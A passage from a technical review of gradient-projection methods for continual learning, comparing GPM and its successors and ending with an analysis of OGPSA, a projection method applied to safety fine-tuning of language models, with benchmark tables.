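2. Take the SVD of R and keep the smallest number of directions whose combined energy reaches a threshold, such as 97% of the total. These directions form M.
3. On the next task, replace every gradient G with G − GMMᵀ.
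4. After that task, record its inputs and subtract the part that M already covers. Take the SVD of the remainder, and add directions to M until M captures the required share of the new task's energy.

On ten tasks of scrambled digits, GPM used about 400 times less memory than OGD and averaged 93.91% accuracy against OGD's 82.56%.

GPM's protected subspace can only grow, so a layer can eventually freeze. Adam-NSCL recomputes the free directions after each task and always counts the direction with the smallest singular value as free. Its layers therefore never freeze completely, but a direction that was protected earlier can become free again. *Balancing Stability and Plasticity through Advanced Null Space in Continual Learning* (Kong, Liu and colleagues, 2022) addresses this by favouring directions that the previous and current null spaces share. On 20 CIFAR-100 tasks, this cut average forgetting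 from 7.67 to 3.66 points and raised final accuracy from 75.53% to 76.31%.

### What the threshold trades away

Suppose a layer has three inputs and one output, and its inputs for three old examples are the columns of

| | Example 1 | Example 2 | Example 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Input 2 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Input 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The singular values are 10, 3 and 1, so the three directions account for 90.9%, 8.2% and 0.9% of the energy. Let the new task's gradient be (2, 2, 1). The table shows the part of this gradient that remains under each rule, and how much the three old outputs change per unit of learning rate.

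| Rule | Surviving gradient | First-order progress kept | Change in old outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No projection | (2, 2, 1) | 100% | −20, −6, −1 |
| GPM, 90% threshold | (0, 2, 1) | 56% | 0, −6, −1 |
| GPM, 95% threshold | (0, 0, 1) | 11% | 0, 0, −1 |
| GPM, 99.5% threshold | (0, 0, 0) | 0% | 0, 0, 0 |
| OWM, α = 1 | (0.02, 0.2, 0.5) | 10% | −0.2, −0.6, −0.5 |

Adam-NSCL matches GPM's 90% threshold with a multiple of 10 and its 95% threshold with a multiple of 5. No multiple above 1 reproduces the last GPM row, because Adam-NSCL always leaves at least one direction free.

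Wang and colleagues varied this multiple on 25 tasks from Tiny ImageNet. They report the final average accuracy and the average fall in accuracy on earlier tasks. Adding the two gives the average accuracy right after the network learned each task, which directly measures plasticity.

| Multiple | Accuracy just after learning | Average fall on earlier tasks | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64.1% | 6.05 points | 58.28% |
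| 20 | 66.0% | 7.19 points | 59.10% |
| 30 | 67.1% | 8.96 points | 58.53% |
| 40 | 68.0% | 10.14 points | 58.22% |
| 50 | 68.2% | 11.57 points | 57.14% |

Loosening the constraint improved new learning by about 4 points but increased forgetting by about 5.5 points. Final accuracy barely changed, so it doesn't reflect most of this trade-off.

Kong and colleagues derive upper bounds intended to show the same trade-off in theory. The bound on the new task's loss falls as the free space grows, because projection removes less of the gradient. Their argument about forgetting is weaker because it relies on the norm of the projection matrix growing with the number of free directions. The usual matrix norm equals 1 whenever at least one direction is free. Their experiments support the trade-off better. As they shrank the free space, forgetting fell steadily, while final accuracy rose and then fell.

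### Running out of free directions

Zeng and colleagues measure a layer's remaining capacity by the rank of P, the number of independent directions in which its weights can still move. With α = 0, each task lowers this rank by the number of new directions in its inputs. Once the old inputs span the whole input space, the layer cannot learn anything more. As remedies, Zeng and colleagues suggest a larger α, gradual forgetting of old constraints, or extra layers.

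Saha and colleagues measured how quickly this happens in GPM. They trained one network on five dissimilar datasets, covering photographs, house numbers, clothing, handwritten digits and letters in various fonts. By the end, GPM had constrained 78% of the gradient space. Average accuracy was 91.22%, compared with 91.54% for joint training, and accuracy on old tasks had fallen by about 1 percentage point. They warn that dissimilar tasks fill the space faster, and that the network cannot learn anything new once it is full.

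The overall percentage hides large differences between layers. Saha and colleagues give counts for single runs on two other benchmarks, each with ten tasks.

| Benchmark and layer | Input directions | Protected after task 1 | Protected after task 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scrambled digits, layer 1 | 784 | 81 | 543 (69%) |
| Scrambled digits, layer 2 | 100 | 60 | 100 (100%) |
| Scrambled digits, layer 3 | 100 | 41 | 88 (88%) |
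| CIFAR-100, convolution 1 | 48 | 7 | 22 (46%) |
| CIFAR-100, convolution 2 | 576 | 125 | 417 (72%) |
| CIFAR-100, convolution 3 | 512 | 197 | 473 (92%) |
| CIFAR-100, fully connected 1 | 1,024 | 80 | 769 (75%) |
| CIFAR-100, fully connected 2 | 2,048 | 98 | 1,012 (49%) |

In the digit network, the second layer was full after task 6, so the network had to learn the last four tasks with that layer frozen. In the CIFAR-100 network, the third convolutional layer had 39 free directions left. The last two tasks had used 34 and 26, so two more similar tasks would probably have filled it.

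Comparing GPM's accuracy just after each task with A-GEM's, both calculated as before, shows the effect on learning. The figures are accurate to about half a point because Saha and colleagues round forgetting to whole points.

| Benchmark | Space constrained by GPM | Just after learning: GPM / A-GEM | Final: GPM / A-GEM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scrambled digits | 69% | 96.6% / 96.2% | 93.9% / 83.6% |
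| CIFAR-100 | 55% | 72.5% / 77.5% | 72.5% / 64.0% |
| miniImageNet (20 tasks) | 76% | 60.4% / 68.6% | 60.4% / 57.2% |
| Five datasets | 78% | 92.0% / 93.6% | 91.2% / 84.0% |

GPM performed better overall on every benchmark because it forgot far less. But it learned new tasks less well, by about 5 points on CIFAR-100 and about 8 on miniImageNet. Different learning rates may explain part of the CIFAR-100 gap, but both methods used the same rate on miniImageNet.

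The size of the gap depends on whether the new task needs the protected directions, not on the share of space that is constrained. The five datasets left the least unconstrained space, yet GPM lost less than 2 points on them. Related tasks are more likely to need the same directions, so SGP and TRGP, two successors to GPM, allow some learning along the protected ones.

### How much of the space needs protection

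GPM protects every direction in which old inputs are strong, even if the resulting changes don't affect later layers. In *Keep Moving*, Anthes, Thorat and colleagues (2023) argue that this can restrict learning more than necessary. In the networks they study, each task has its own output layer, or readout, which stays fixed after training on that task. A readout for ten classes has ten weight vectors, so it responds to at most ten directions of activity in the layer below. That layer has 128 units in their CIFAR network, so activations can change in at least 118 directions without affecting the old task.

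The saving shrinks as tasks accumulate. Together, ten readouts of this kind could respond to 100 of the 128 directions, so a tighter definition of the protected subspace may only delay running out of free directions.

Anthes and colleagues tested the idea on a linear network with 11 hidden units, which learned to classify the digits 0 to 4 and then 5 to 9. They split each update into a part that affects the first readout's output and a part that does not, and scaled the two separately. Blocking the part that affects the output preserved the first task about as well as freezing the hidden layer did, with no loss of plasticity compared with unrestricted training. Restricting the other part as well made the second task harder to learn and added no stability.

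A deep nonlinear network gave similar results. The relevant directions were estimated from gradients of the old task's loss and re-estimated on old data every 200 steps. Blocking updates along those directions prevented almost all forgetting and reduced plasticity slightly. Restricting updates along the remaining directions reduced plasticity much more.

Anthes and colleagues also trained a network on 11 tasks with several existing methods. EWC, which penalizes changes to weights that mattered for old tasks, suppressed both visible and invisible changes and lost plasticity as the penalty grew. GEM kept its plasticity even at high stability. They did not test GPM, so how much it protects unnecessarily remains unknown. Their more precise estimate for deep networks also requires the old data that GPM is designed to do without.

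### The reachable set

Projection leaves the loss function unchanged but limits which weights training can reach. While M stays fixed, every update has the form Z(I − MMᵀ) for some matrix Z. Adding such updates together gives another of the same form, so after any number of steps

W = W₀ + Z(I − MMᵀ)

where W₀ is the starting point. If M holds k directions, this reachable set has m(n − k) dimensions. Multiplying both sides by M gives WM = W₀M, which means that the layer's response to the protected directions never changes, whatever the new data contains.

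The weights that minimize the sum of the old and new losses, called the joint optimum, may require a different response to earlier inputs. Suppose a model has two weights, starts at (1, 0), and may not change the first. The old loss is (w₁ − 1)² and the new loss is (w₁ − 3)² + (w₂ − 2)². Projected training ends at (1, 2), with an old loss of 0 and a new loss of 4. The joint optimum is (2, 2), where each loss is 1. Projection gives a total loss of 4 instead of 2, but someone who cannot accept any harm to the old task might still prefer it.

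Now suppose the old task works equally well for any w₁ of at least 1, just as a classifier's answer can stay correct when its score rises. The point (3, 2) then brings both losses to zero, but training with full projection still stops at (1, 2), where the new loss is 4. Conflict-only projection with an up-to-date old gradient could reach (3, 2), because raising w₁ no longer conflicts with the old task.

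OWM holds its outputs on old tasks fixed, even where other outputs would be just as good, so it searches only part of the set of solutions to those tasks. Zeng and colleagues picture the search as ending where the solutions to the old and new tasks overlap, but that overlap may lie outside the part OWM searches.

Large networks usually have many equally good solutions, so excluding one joint optimum may do little harm, at least while the protected subspace is small. *Towards Better Plasticity-Stability Trade-off in Incremental Learning* (2021) deliberately goes outside the set of solutions reachable with projected updates. It trains one copy of the network with Adam-NSCL and another on the new task without projection, then takes a weighted average of the two.

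### PLATE: estimating the constraint from weights

OWM, Adam-NSCL and GPM all record activations on a task's data while that data is still available. Developers who fine-tune a pretrained language model often have no access to its original training data. NSPO, a null-space method for safety training, uses a sample of general data instead. PLATE (Cosentino, 2026) uses no old data and estimates the free directions from the pretrained weights.

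PLATE freezes the original weights and adds a trainable update to each chosen layer:

ΔW = BAQᵀ

The matrix B selects r output neurons whose weights closely resemble those of other neurons. The columns of Q are k input directions along which the remaining neurons' weights have little energy. PLATE computes B and Q once, before training, and then trains only A, which has r × k entries. The formula therefore explicitly describes the set of weight updates that training can reach. A larger r gives the model more room to learn, while a higher energy threshold makes k smaller and the constraint stricter.

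The method assumes that pretrained weights align with the main directions in the data that produced them, so old inputs have little energy in directions where the weights have little. Cosentino bases this on a mathematical result for a simplified linear network. The assumption could fail when a layer has learned to ignore a strong but irrelevant feature of its inputs. PLATE would treat that feature's direction as free because the weights have little energy there, and an update in that direction could change old outputs considerably.

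Cosentino also proves that an approximate constraint still allows some forgetting in the worst case. Let ε be the largest first-order change in old outputs that an allowed update of length 1 can cause. Under assumptions about the curvature of the old loss, some allowed update of small length ρ raises that loss by at least about cρ²ε², where c is a positive constant. An upper bound also scales with ρ²ε², so a smaller ε reduces worst-case forgetting.

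In one experiment, Cosentino trained the language model Qwen2.5-7B on reasoning examples, using either PLATE or LoRA, a standard method that trains a small low-rank update. Both methods raised scores on mathematics tests by about 13 points. LoRA also lowered the score on an instruction-following test by about 16 points, a drop that PLATE almost entirely avoided. With a different model and dataset, however, LoRA learned the new task better when both methods had few trainable weights.

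Control experiments suggest that the choice of input directions explains most of PLATE's protection. On a two-task digit benchmark, replacing Q with random or high-energy directions raised forgetting from 0.20% to between 1.5% and 2.4%, about 8 to 12 times as much. Choosing the output neurons at random left forgetting almost unchanged. In a 3-billion-weight language model, random input directions changed the output distribution on general text two to three times as much as PLATE's did. The weights seem to contain useful information about which directions to protect, but the advantage over random directions was smaller in the language model.

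*Memory-Free Continual Learning with Null Space Adaptation for Zero-Shot Vision-Language Models* (2025) applies a related idea to a sequence of tasks. Before each task, the method takes the SVD of the current weights, then trains an update within their low-energy directions and merges it into the model. The directions can therefore change with every task, but the method stores no old activations, so it can't check whether the new directions are still safe to update.

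## Evidence that the removed component carries useful signal

Suppose a linear model multiplies each of two inputs by its own weight and adds the results. Both weights start at zero. Task A has one training example, with input (1, 0). The true answer is 1, but the example is mislabeled as 1.4, so training sets the weights to (1.4, 0). Task B has the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), both correctly labeled 1, so only weights of (1, 1) fit its data.

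Full projection protects A's input direction, which freezes the first weight. Training on B then ends with weights (1.4, 1), and A's error of 0.4 on the input (1, 0) remains for both tasks. Ordinary training on B reaches (1, 1), which is correct for both tasks, so in this case the removed component would have corrected A's error.

If B's true first weight is instead 0 and A's stays at 1, B's gradient still pushes the first weight down, but ordinary training ends at (0, 1), where A's error is 1.

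| B's true weights | Training on B | Final weights | A's error | B's error on (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | Full projection | (1.4, 1) | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| (1, 1) | No projection | (1, 1) | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | Full projection | (1.4, 1) | 0.4 | 1.4 |
| (0, 1) | No projection | (0, 1) | 1 | 0 |

We cannot tell from B's gradient alone whether a change is helpful or harmful. If A's label of 1.4 had been correct, the same gradient as in the first case would have interfered with A. Storing A's example would not help, because its label is wrong. Any movement away from 1.4 raises A's training loss, so GEM would treat B's correction as a conflict almost immediately.

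In CORD's experiments, keeping aligned components gave no consistent benefit. More evidence comes from five other methods that relax GPM, which blocks updates along the main input directions of old tasks.

### Five ways to restore part of the component

*TRGP* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2022) lets a new task reuse old weights without changing them. Before training, it computes the new task's gradient on one batch. In each layer, it then selects up to two old tasks whose input directions contain the largest parts of that gradient, provided each part is at least half as long as the whole gradient.

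The shared weights W still train under full projection. For each selected old task, TRGP also learns a small square matrix Q, and the new task uses the weights

W − WBBᵀ + WBQBᵀ

where the columns of B are the old task's protected directions. The formula replaces the old weights along those directions with a transformed version. TRGP stores Q and uses it only for the new task.

To show why this can matter, Lin and colleagues describe a second task with the same labels as the first but with the sign of every input reversed. If the tasks share a classifier, the whole gradient lies in the protected subspace, so full projection removes it and the model learns nothing from the second task. In a linear layer, setting Q to minus the identity matrix would solve the second task. In the opening example, a suitable Q could correct the first weight for B, but the error on A would remain.

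*Beyond Not-Forgetting* (Lin, Fan and colleagues, 2022) introduces CUBER, which can also change the shared weights along old tasks' directions. CUBER stores each old task's loss gradient at the end of that task's training and compares it with the new task's gradient.

| Overlap with old directions | Agreement with stored gradient | Update in that layer |
|---|---|---|
| Small | Any | Full projection |
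| Large | Low | Full projection, plus a matrix Q |
| Large | High | Training along the old directions with a penalty on changes, plus a matrix Q |

In the main experiments, high agreement means a cosine of at least zero. CUBER repeats this check during training and returns to full projection if the check fails. Repeating the check matters because an update can help an old task at first and harm it later. In the second case above, lowering the first weight from 1.4 to 1 improves A, but lowering it below 1 makes A worse.

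But the stored gradient may not show this change. In the example, A's loss gradient is zero after training, so its dot product with B's gradient is zero in both cases. The size of the overlap doesn't help either. The part of B's gradient along A's direction is 37% as long as the whole gradient in the helpful case and 81% in the harmful one, so a threshold of one half would select only the harmful case.

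Saha and Roy (2023), in *Continual Learning with Scaled Gradient Projection*, introduced SGP, which gives each protected direction an importance based on its singular value s:

λ = (α + 1)s / (αs + s_max)

Here s_max is the largest singular value and α is a constant that controls how strict the protection is. SGP keeps a fraction 1 − λ of the gradient along each direction. As α grows, every λ approaches 1 and SGP becomes GPM.

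In the earlier three-input example, with singular values of 10, 3 and 1, SGP with α = 1 reduces the gradient (2, 2, 1) to (0, 1.08, 0.82), which keeps 33% of the first-order progress. With α = 10, it leaves (0, 0.35, 0.45) and keeps 13%. After each new task, SGP adds that task's importance values to the old ones, up to a maximum of 1, so protection increases over time.

*Restricted Orthogonal Gradient Projection for Continual Learning* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) presents ROGO, a method that releases the protected directions the new task most needs. ROGO finds the main directions of the new task's gradients and releases any protected direction that lies within a chosen angle of the subspace they span. Updates then no longer have to be perpendicular to the whole protected subspace. ROGO repeats the search during training because the gradients change. It learns the weight changes through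 a scaling matrix, with a penalty for departing from the identity, and merges them into the shared weights when the task ends.

*CODE-CL* uses conceptors, which are matrices that act as soft projections. If R is the average of xxᵀ over a task's inputs x, the conceptor is

C = R(R + α⁻²I)⁻¹

Replacing a gradient G with G − GC removes most of its component along strong input directions and less along weak ones, much as in OWM. A larger aperture α gives stricter protection. CODE-CL also looks for directions that old and new tasks share, and makes up to K of them available to the new task.

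Of these methods, only CUBER compares the new gradient with an old loss gradient. The others use the overlap between tasks or the strength of old inputs, neither of which shows whether a change would improve an old task.

### Results against GPM

The table gives final average accuracy, followed by backward transfer in percentage points, where negative values mean forgetting.

| Method | CIFAR-100 | miniImageNet | Scrambled digits | Five datasets |
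|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPM | 72.5% / −0.9 | 60.4% / −0.7 | 93.9% / −3 | 91.2% / −1 |
| TRGP | 74.5% / −0.9 | 61.8% / −0.5 | 96.3% / −0.8 | 93.6% / −0.0 |
| CUBER | 75.5% / +0.1 | 62.7% / +0.2 | 97.3% / −0.0 | 93.5% / 0.0 |
| SGP | 76.1% / −1 | 62.8% / −1 | – | – |
| ROGO | 74.0% / −1.4 | 63.7% / −0.1 | 94.2% / −2.4 | – |
| CODE-CL | 77.2% / −1.1 | 68.8% / −1.1 | – | 93.3% / −0.3 |

Every method beats GPM on every benchmark with available results, but the figures come from separate papers, whose measurements of small amounts of forgetting often differ. For TRGP on CIFAR-100, for example, Lin and colleagues report backward transfer of −0.9 points and Yang and colleagues report −0.42, so differences of less than a point are weak evidence.

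### Gains from stored parameters

TRGP's matrices give each task some weights of its own. Yang and colleagues found that after 20 miniImageNet tasks, TRGP had added about 50 times as many parameters as the original network had. Lin and colleagues, however, describe the extra memory as marginal and controllable.

Stored parameters can improve accuracy without improving new learning, as they did on the scrambled digits. TRGP's final accuracy there was 2.43 points higher than GPM's, but its accuracy just after learning each task was only 0.17 points higher, so most of the gain came from less forgetting. At test time, TRGP can restore each task's own version of the weights if it knows which task an image belongs to, whereas GPM uses the same weights for all ten tasks. On the other three benchmarks, accuracy just after learning rose by 2.0 to 2.4 points, so the new tasks did benefit.

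To isolate the effect of storage, Yang and colleagues changed TRGP to merge its matrices into the shared weights after each task, with the same kind of penalty as ROGO. They also made a version of ROGO that stores parameters for each task. The table gives final accuracy, with merged TRGP shown at the best of three penalty strengths.

| Benchmark | GPM | TRGP, stored | TRGP, merged | ROGO | ROGO, stored |
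|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 72.5% | 74.5% | 72.5% | 74.0% | 75.3% |
| miniImageNet | 60.4% | 61.8% | 58.8% | 63.7% | 62.8% |
| Scrambled digits | 93.9% | 96.3% | 76.6% | 94.2% | 97.0% |
| Mixture of seven datasets | 77.5% | 83.5% | 74.7% | 77.9% | 83.6% |

When its changes were merged into the shared weights instead of stored separately, TRGP lost its entire advantage over GPM. This doesn't prove the restored component was useless. TRGP is designed to leave the shared weights unchanged in the old subspaces, so it selects those subspaces whole, and merging the changes can then overwrite far more than necessary.

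ROGO's advantage over GPM is better evidence of recovered signal because ROGO keeps no parameters for individual tasks. It gained 1.6 points over GPM on CIFAR-100 and 3.3 on miniImageNet, but only 0.3 on scrambled digits and 0.4 on the mixture. Storing parameters for each task raised accuracy by a further 2.8 points on the digits and 5.7 on the mixture, which suggests that most of the improvement on these two benchmarks comes from separate weights for each task. The comparison is not exact because the version with stored parameters also usually released more than 80% of the protected directions.

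CODE-CL's experiments on the five datasets raise the same issue. Accuracy rose from 91.67% with K = 0 to 93.32% with K = 80, and backward transfer improved from −1.36 to −0.25 points. The first 20 directions produced about 60% of the accuracy gain. But freeing more shared directions also takes more memory, and overwriting shared weights would normally increase forgetting. Forgetting fell instead, which suggests that task-specific parameters explain at least part of the gain.

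### Gains from tuning

SGP's 3.6-point advantage on CIFAR-100 is hard to interpret because Saha and Roy used a learning rate of 0.05 for SGP and 0.01 for GPM. With equal learning rates, SGP's advantage was smaller, at 2.4 points on miniImageNet and 1.3 on a version of CIFAR-100 with 20 tasks of related classes. Saha and Roy also chose a different α for each benchmark, and GPM has no corresponding setting to tune.

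Training length complicates the miniImageNet results. The original TRGP experiments trained each task for up to 100 epochs, or passes through its data. Saha and Roy followed GPM's setup, with 10 epochs per task, and measured 60.93% for TRGP. That is half a point above GPM, which is less than either method's standard deviation (0.94 points for TRGP and 0.61 for GPM).

CODE-CL also trained for up to 100 epochs on miniImageNet. Its 68.8% accuracy is far above the other methods' results, but attributing the difference to conceptors would require running GPM under the same conditions.

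This objection applies less to ROGO's improvement on CIFAR-100, because Yang and colleagues used the same learning rate, batch size and protection threshold as earlier GPM experiments. But they did tune ROGO's release threshold and penalty.

### How much of the component to restore

Yang and colleagues varied ROGO's release threshold, a minimum cosine, on CIFAR-100. Lowering it lets ROGO release directions less closely aligned with the new task's gradients. The table's figures for accuracy just after learning a task are estimates based on the final accuracy and the average drop on earlier tasks.

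| Minimum cosine for release | Just after learning | Average fall on earlier tasks | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No release (GPM) | 73.1% | 0.72 points | 72.48% |
| 0.99 | 74.9% | 1.34 points | 73.70% |
| 0.95 in convolutional layers, 0.90 elsewhere | 75.3% | 1.43 points | 74.04% |
| 0.80 | 75.2% | 2.04 points | 73.34% |
| 0.50 | 74.7% | 2.41 points | 72.58% |
| 0.20 | 74.6% | 2.97 points | 71.97% |

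Most of the benefit came from a small part of the removed component. At the best setting, ROGO released 11% to 26% of the protected directions in each convolutional layer and less than 1% in each fully connected layer. Releasing more directions increased forgetting without improving learning on new tasks.

The penalty on changes also worked best at a moderate strength. With no penalty, accuracy was 72.43%, about the same as GPM's. It rose to 74.04% with a penalty weight of 1 and fell to 72.65% with a weight of 50. A very strong penalty almost restores full projection, and having no penalty allows too much damage to earlier tasks.

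SGP gives similar evidence without choosing directions to release. Saha and Roy found that its accuracy approached GPM's as α became large. The best α was 1 on miniImageNet and between 5 and 10 on CIFAR-100. After 20 miniImageNet tasks, SGP fully blocked only about 18% of the stored directions in the layer before the classifier, whereas GPM would have blocked all of them.

The benefit extends beyond image classification. When Saha and Roy trained an agent on six Atari games in sequence, SGP accumulated 12% more normalized reward overall than GPM. The difference was clearest in the fifth game, where GPM's stricter constraints seemed to limit learning.

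SGP's protection depends partly on when training stops, because scaling a gradient slows movement along a direction but doesn't change where that movement ends. In the opening example, if training kept only 10% of the gradient on the first weight, that weight would still reach the value that is best for B, given enough steps. ROGO's penalty, by contrast, changes the solution that training approaches.

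### Improving old tasks

Restoring part of the removed component mostly improves learning on new tasks. ROGO and SGP both learned CIFAR-100 tasks better than GPM but forgot slightly more. CUBER is a more direct test of whether new training can improve old tasks, because it keeps TRGP's matrices and adds updates along old directions.

CUBER's final accuracy was about 1 point higher than TRGP's on CIFAR-100, miniImageNet and scrambled digits, and 0.1 points lower on the five-dataset benchmark. With CUBER, backward transfer became slightly positive on CIFAR-100 and miniImageNet. On these two benchmarks, CUBER was also about 0.8 points ahead of TRGP just after learning each task, so part of its advantage came from learning new tasks better rather than from backward transfer.

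Lin and colleagues also split the first 50 CIFAR-100 classes into seven tasks, some of which shared classes. For most new tasks, CUBER correctly identified a related old task. After training on the new task, accuracy on the selected old task rose by an average of 0.33 points with CUBER and fell by 0.23 with TRGP. Each task has 1,000 test images, so CUBER's gain is about three more correct answers per task.

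Raising CUBER's cosine threshold from 0 to 0.5 reduced backward transfer on CIFAR-100 from 0.22 to 0.01 points, but final accuracy stayed at about 75.5%. Improvements to old tasks therefore contributed very little to final accuracy on this benchmark.

Lin and colleagues also give conditions under which unprojected training would help. For two tasks, they prove that training on B for k steps does not raise A's loss if every gradient has a cosine of at least ε₂ with A's stored gradient a, and if the learning rate satisfies

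η ≤ 4ε₂‖a‖ / (HBk¹·⁵)

where H bounds the curvature of the loss and B bounds the length of the gradients. But the main experiments set ε₂ to zero, and the inequality then allows only a learning rate of zero. It also allows no movement if A's final gradient is zero, as in the opening example.

Another of their theorems states that, for convex losses, unprojected training on B converges to the minimum of the two tasks' summed loss. The proof shows only that the summed loss keeps falling by an amount that depends on B's gradient. That gradient reaches zero at B's own minimum, which may not minimize the sum. The theorem's conditions also limit how far the weights can move in total, so the argument supports a short period of useful transfer but not training to completion without projection.

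### What theory says about removal

Bennani, Doan and Sugiyama (2020), in *Generalisation Guarantees for Continual Learning with Orthogonal Gradient Descent*, study OGD in the neural tangent kernel regime, an idealization of very wide networks. In this regime, the weights move so little that the output is a linear function of their changes, so the gradient of each output with respect to the weights stays fixed throughout training.

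In this regime, OGD provably prevents forgetting on old training examples over any number of tasks, provided it stores enough gradients. This works because the stored gradients never become outdated.

OGD's guarantee preserves wrong predictions as well as correct ones. In the opening example, the guarantee's linear assumption holds exactly, and full projection keeps A's prediction at the wrong value of 1.4. Bennani and colleagues derive upper bounds on generalization error for OGD and ordinary training, but these bounds don't establish which method has the lower actual error. They also found in experiments that changes in the network's output gradients matter in practice, so the guarantee may not hold for ordinary networks.

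Lin, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Theory on Forgetting and Generalization of Continual Learning*, analyse sequential training without projection. Their linear model has p weights, and each task has n < p training examples with random Gaussian inputs. Training starts from the previous task's weights and fits the new examples exactly.

Let E be the expected squared distance between the current weights and A's true weights. Let d be the distance between the true weights of A and B, and σ² the variance of the noise in B's labels. After training on B, the expected squared distance from A's true weights is

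E′ = (1 − n/p)E + (n/p)d² + nσ²/(p − n − 1)

when p is greater than n + 1. Training on B therefore improves A exactly when

d² + pσ²/(p − n − 1) < E

The left side grows with the difference between the tasks and with the noise in B's labels, while the right side is the existing error on A. New training can therefore improve the solution to an old task if the tasks are similar enough and the old solution is inaccurate enough.

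Lin, Ju and colleagues conclude from their general formulas that generalization error falls as tasks become more similar, but that forgetting does not always fall. Forgetting is the increase in a task's error since the model first learned it. If dissimilar earlier tasks made the error high at that point, the model may have less accuracy to lose, so low forgetting does not necessarily mean good performance.

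### When removal is costly

Removing the component is harmless when the two tasks' input directions are perpendicular, and does the most harm when the tasks share directions but the new task needs different weights along them.

Suppose tasks A and B share one weight, and its true values for the two tasks differ by d. A's data give an estimate with noise variance s_A², and B's data give an independent estimate with noise variance s_B². The expected squared errors are as follows.

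| Final weight | Error on A | Error on B |
|---|---|---|
| A's estimate (full projection) | s_A² | s_A² + d² |
| B's estimate (no projection) | s_B² + d² | s_B² |
| Halfway between them | (s_A² + s_B² + d²)/4 | (s_A² + s_B² + d²)/4 |

Full projection is best for A if A's estimate is already very accurate. Replacing that estimate with B's improves A only if s_B² + d² is less than s_A². Moving halfway toward B's estimate improves A when s_B² + d² is less than three times s_A².

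If the two estimates are equally noisy, the halfway point has half the total error of either extreme, whatever the value of d. This helps explain why partial release can work better than either full projection or unrestricted training. Protecting A can still be right when B would benefit from a change, because if A's estimate is exact and d is large, even moving halfway substantially harms A.

In practice, d and the accuracy of A's solution are hard to estimate. Neither can be determined from B's gradient, and A's training examples can contain the same errors that B might correct. Accurate held-out examples from A would give a better test, but GPM and its successors work without old data.

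## Safety training projected away from capability directions

When projection protects capability during safety training, any hidden loss falls first on safety. The size of that loss depends on how much safety and capability overlap. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, found that directions that amplify safe behaviour in a model also amplify useful behaviour. If that holds for gradients, removing capability directions will also remove some safety. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) found only a small overlap between the activation directions for correct reasoning and for refusal. In the middle and deep layers of two models, their cosine was consistently negative, averaging about −0.13. If gradients had the same overlap, projection would remove only 1.7% of their first-order progress.

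### OGPSA: two reference gradients

Sun, Zhang and colleagues call their method orthogonal gradient projection for safety alignment (OGPSA). Every K training steps, it computes one gradient on examples of helpful answers and another on truthful ones. Like OGD, it makes these gradients perpendicular to each other. It then removes the components along both from every safety gradient until the next refresh. This is full projection, and the protected subspace has two dimensions in a model of more than 7 billion weights. The reference data consists of 200 examples from UltraFeedback, a collection of rated answers, and 200 from HaluEval, which pairs correct answers with hallucinated ones.

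Sun, Zhang and colleagues prove that the projected gradient gives the steepest descent on the safety loss among directions that leave both reference losses unchanged to first order.

The OGPSA experiments used Llama3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, with 10,000 prompts from the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF and refusals written by GPT-4o-mini. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate the refusals. Direct preference optimization (DPO) makes each refusal more likely relative to an unsafe answer. A third recipe, SFT-DPO, runs SFT and then DPO. At the batch size used, SFT takes about 234 steps with a refresh every 30, and DPO takes about 78 steps with a refresh every 5.

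### The headline score

The main result is an "Avg. Gain", the mean relative change from the original model over ten benchmarks, so a benchmark counts for more when the original model did badly on it. With SFT-DPO on Qwen, OGPSA raises the Avg. Gain from 33.98% to 42.74%.

SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, accounts for most of OGPSA's improvement in the ten-benchmark mean on Qwen. The model answered 3.33% of the questions correctly before safety training, 0.53% after ordinary SFT-DPO and 3.03% after SFT-DPO with OGPSA. The recovery of 2.5 percentage points equals 75% of the original score, so it adds 7.5 points to the mean, which rises by 8.8 in total. On Llama, Avg. Gain rises from 19.74% to 32.98%, and SimpleQA accounts for more than the whole increase, since the other nine benchmarks together lower the average by about 2.5 points.

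The same weighting exaggerates one of the losses. On toxic prompts from WildChat, a dataset of real conversations, Llama's refusal rate falls from 59.4% to 45.8% under projection. Because the original model refused only 15.8%, this drop alone lowers the mean by 8.6 points.

Plain averages avoid the problem. The table averages the four safety benchmarks and the six others, which cover knowledge, instruction following, helpfulness and robustness.

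| Model and training | Safety: ordinary / OGPSA | Capability: ordinary / OGPSA |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, SFT | 79.8% / 80.1% | 47.0% / 48.7% |
| Llama, DPO | 72.9% / 73.8% | 40.4% / 49.2% |
| Llama, SFT-DPO | 79.7% / 80.0% | 43.1% / 47.9% |
| Qwen, SFT | 85.4% / 83.1% | 53.7% / 55.7% |
| Qwen, DPO | 72.6% / 78.9% | 55.3% / 56.5% |
| Qwen, SFT-DPO | 88.4% / 87.8% | 51.8% / 55.0% |

Before safety training, capability averaged 49.3% for Llama and 56.9% for Qwen, so OGPSA recovered between 62% and 99% of the lost capability in every setting. Average safety changed little except in DPO on Qwen. These averages are stronger evidence for the method than the headline result, because they give SimpleQA no more weight than any other benchmark.

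### Where safety falls

The stable safety averages hide changes that partly cancel. The next table gives the effect of OGPSA on each safety benchmark, in percentage points.

| Model and training | XSTest | Stereotype | WildChat | StrongReject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, SFT | +3.0 | +3.5 | −3.0 | −2.5 |
| Llama, DPO | +14.0 | +5.6 | −4.4 | −11.8 |
| Llama, SFT-DPO | +4.5 | +15.5 | −13.6 | −5.4 |
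| Qwen, SFT | +0.5 | 0.0 | −6.6 | −3.1 |
| Qwen, DPO | +7.5 | +0.8 | +8.0 | +9.0 |
| Qwen, SFT-DPO | −2.0 | +0.4 | −2.2 | +1.6 |

XSTest measures refusals of plainly harmful requests, Stereotype measures refusals of questions that invite prejudice, and StrongReject measures resistance to two jailbreaks.

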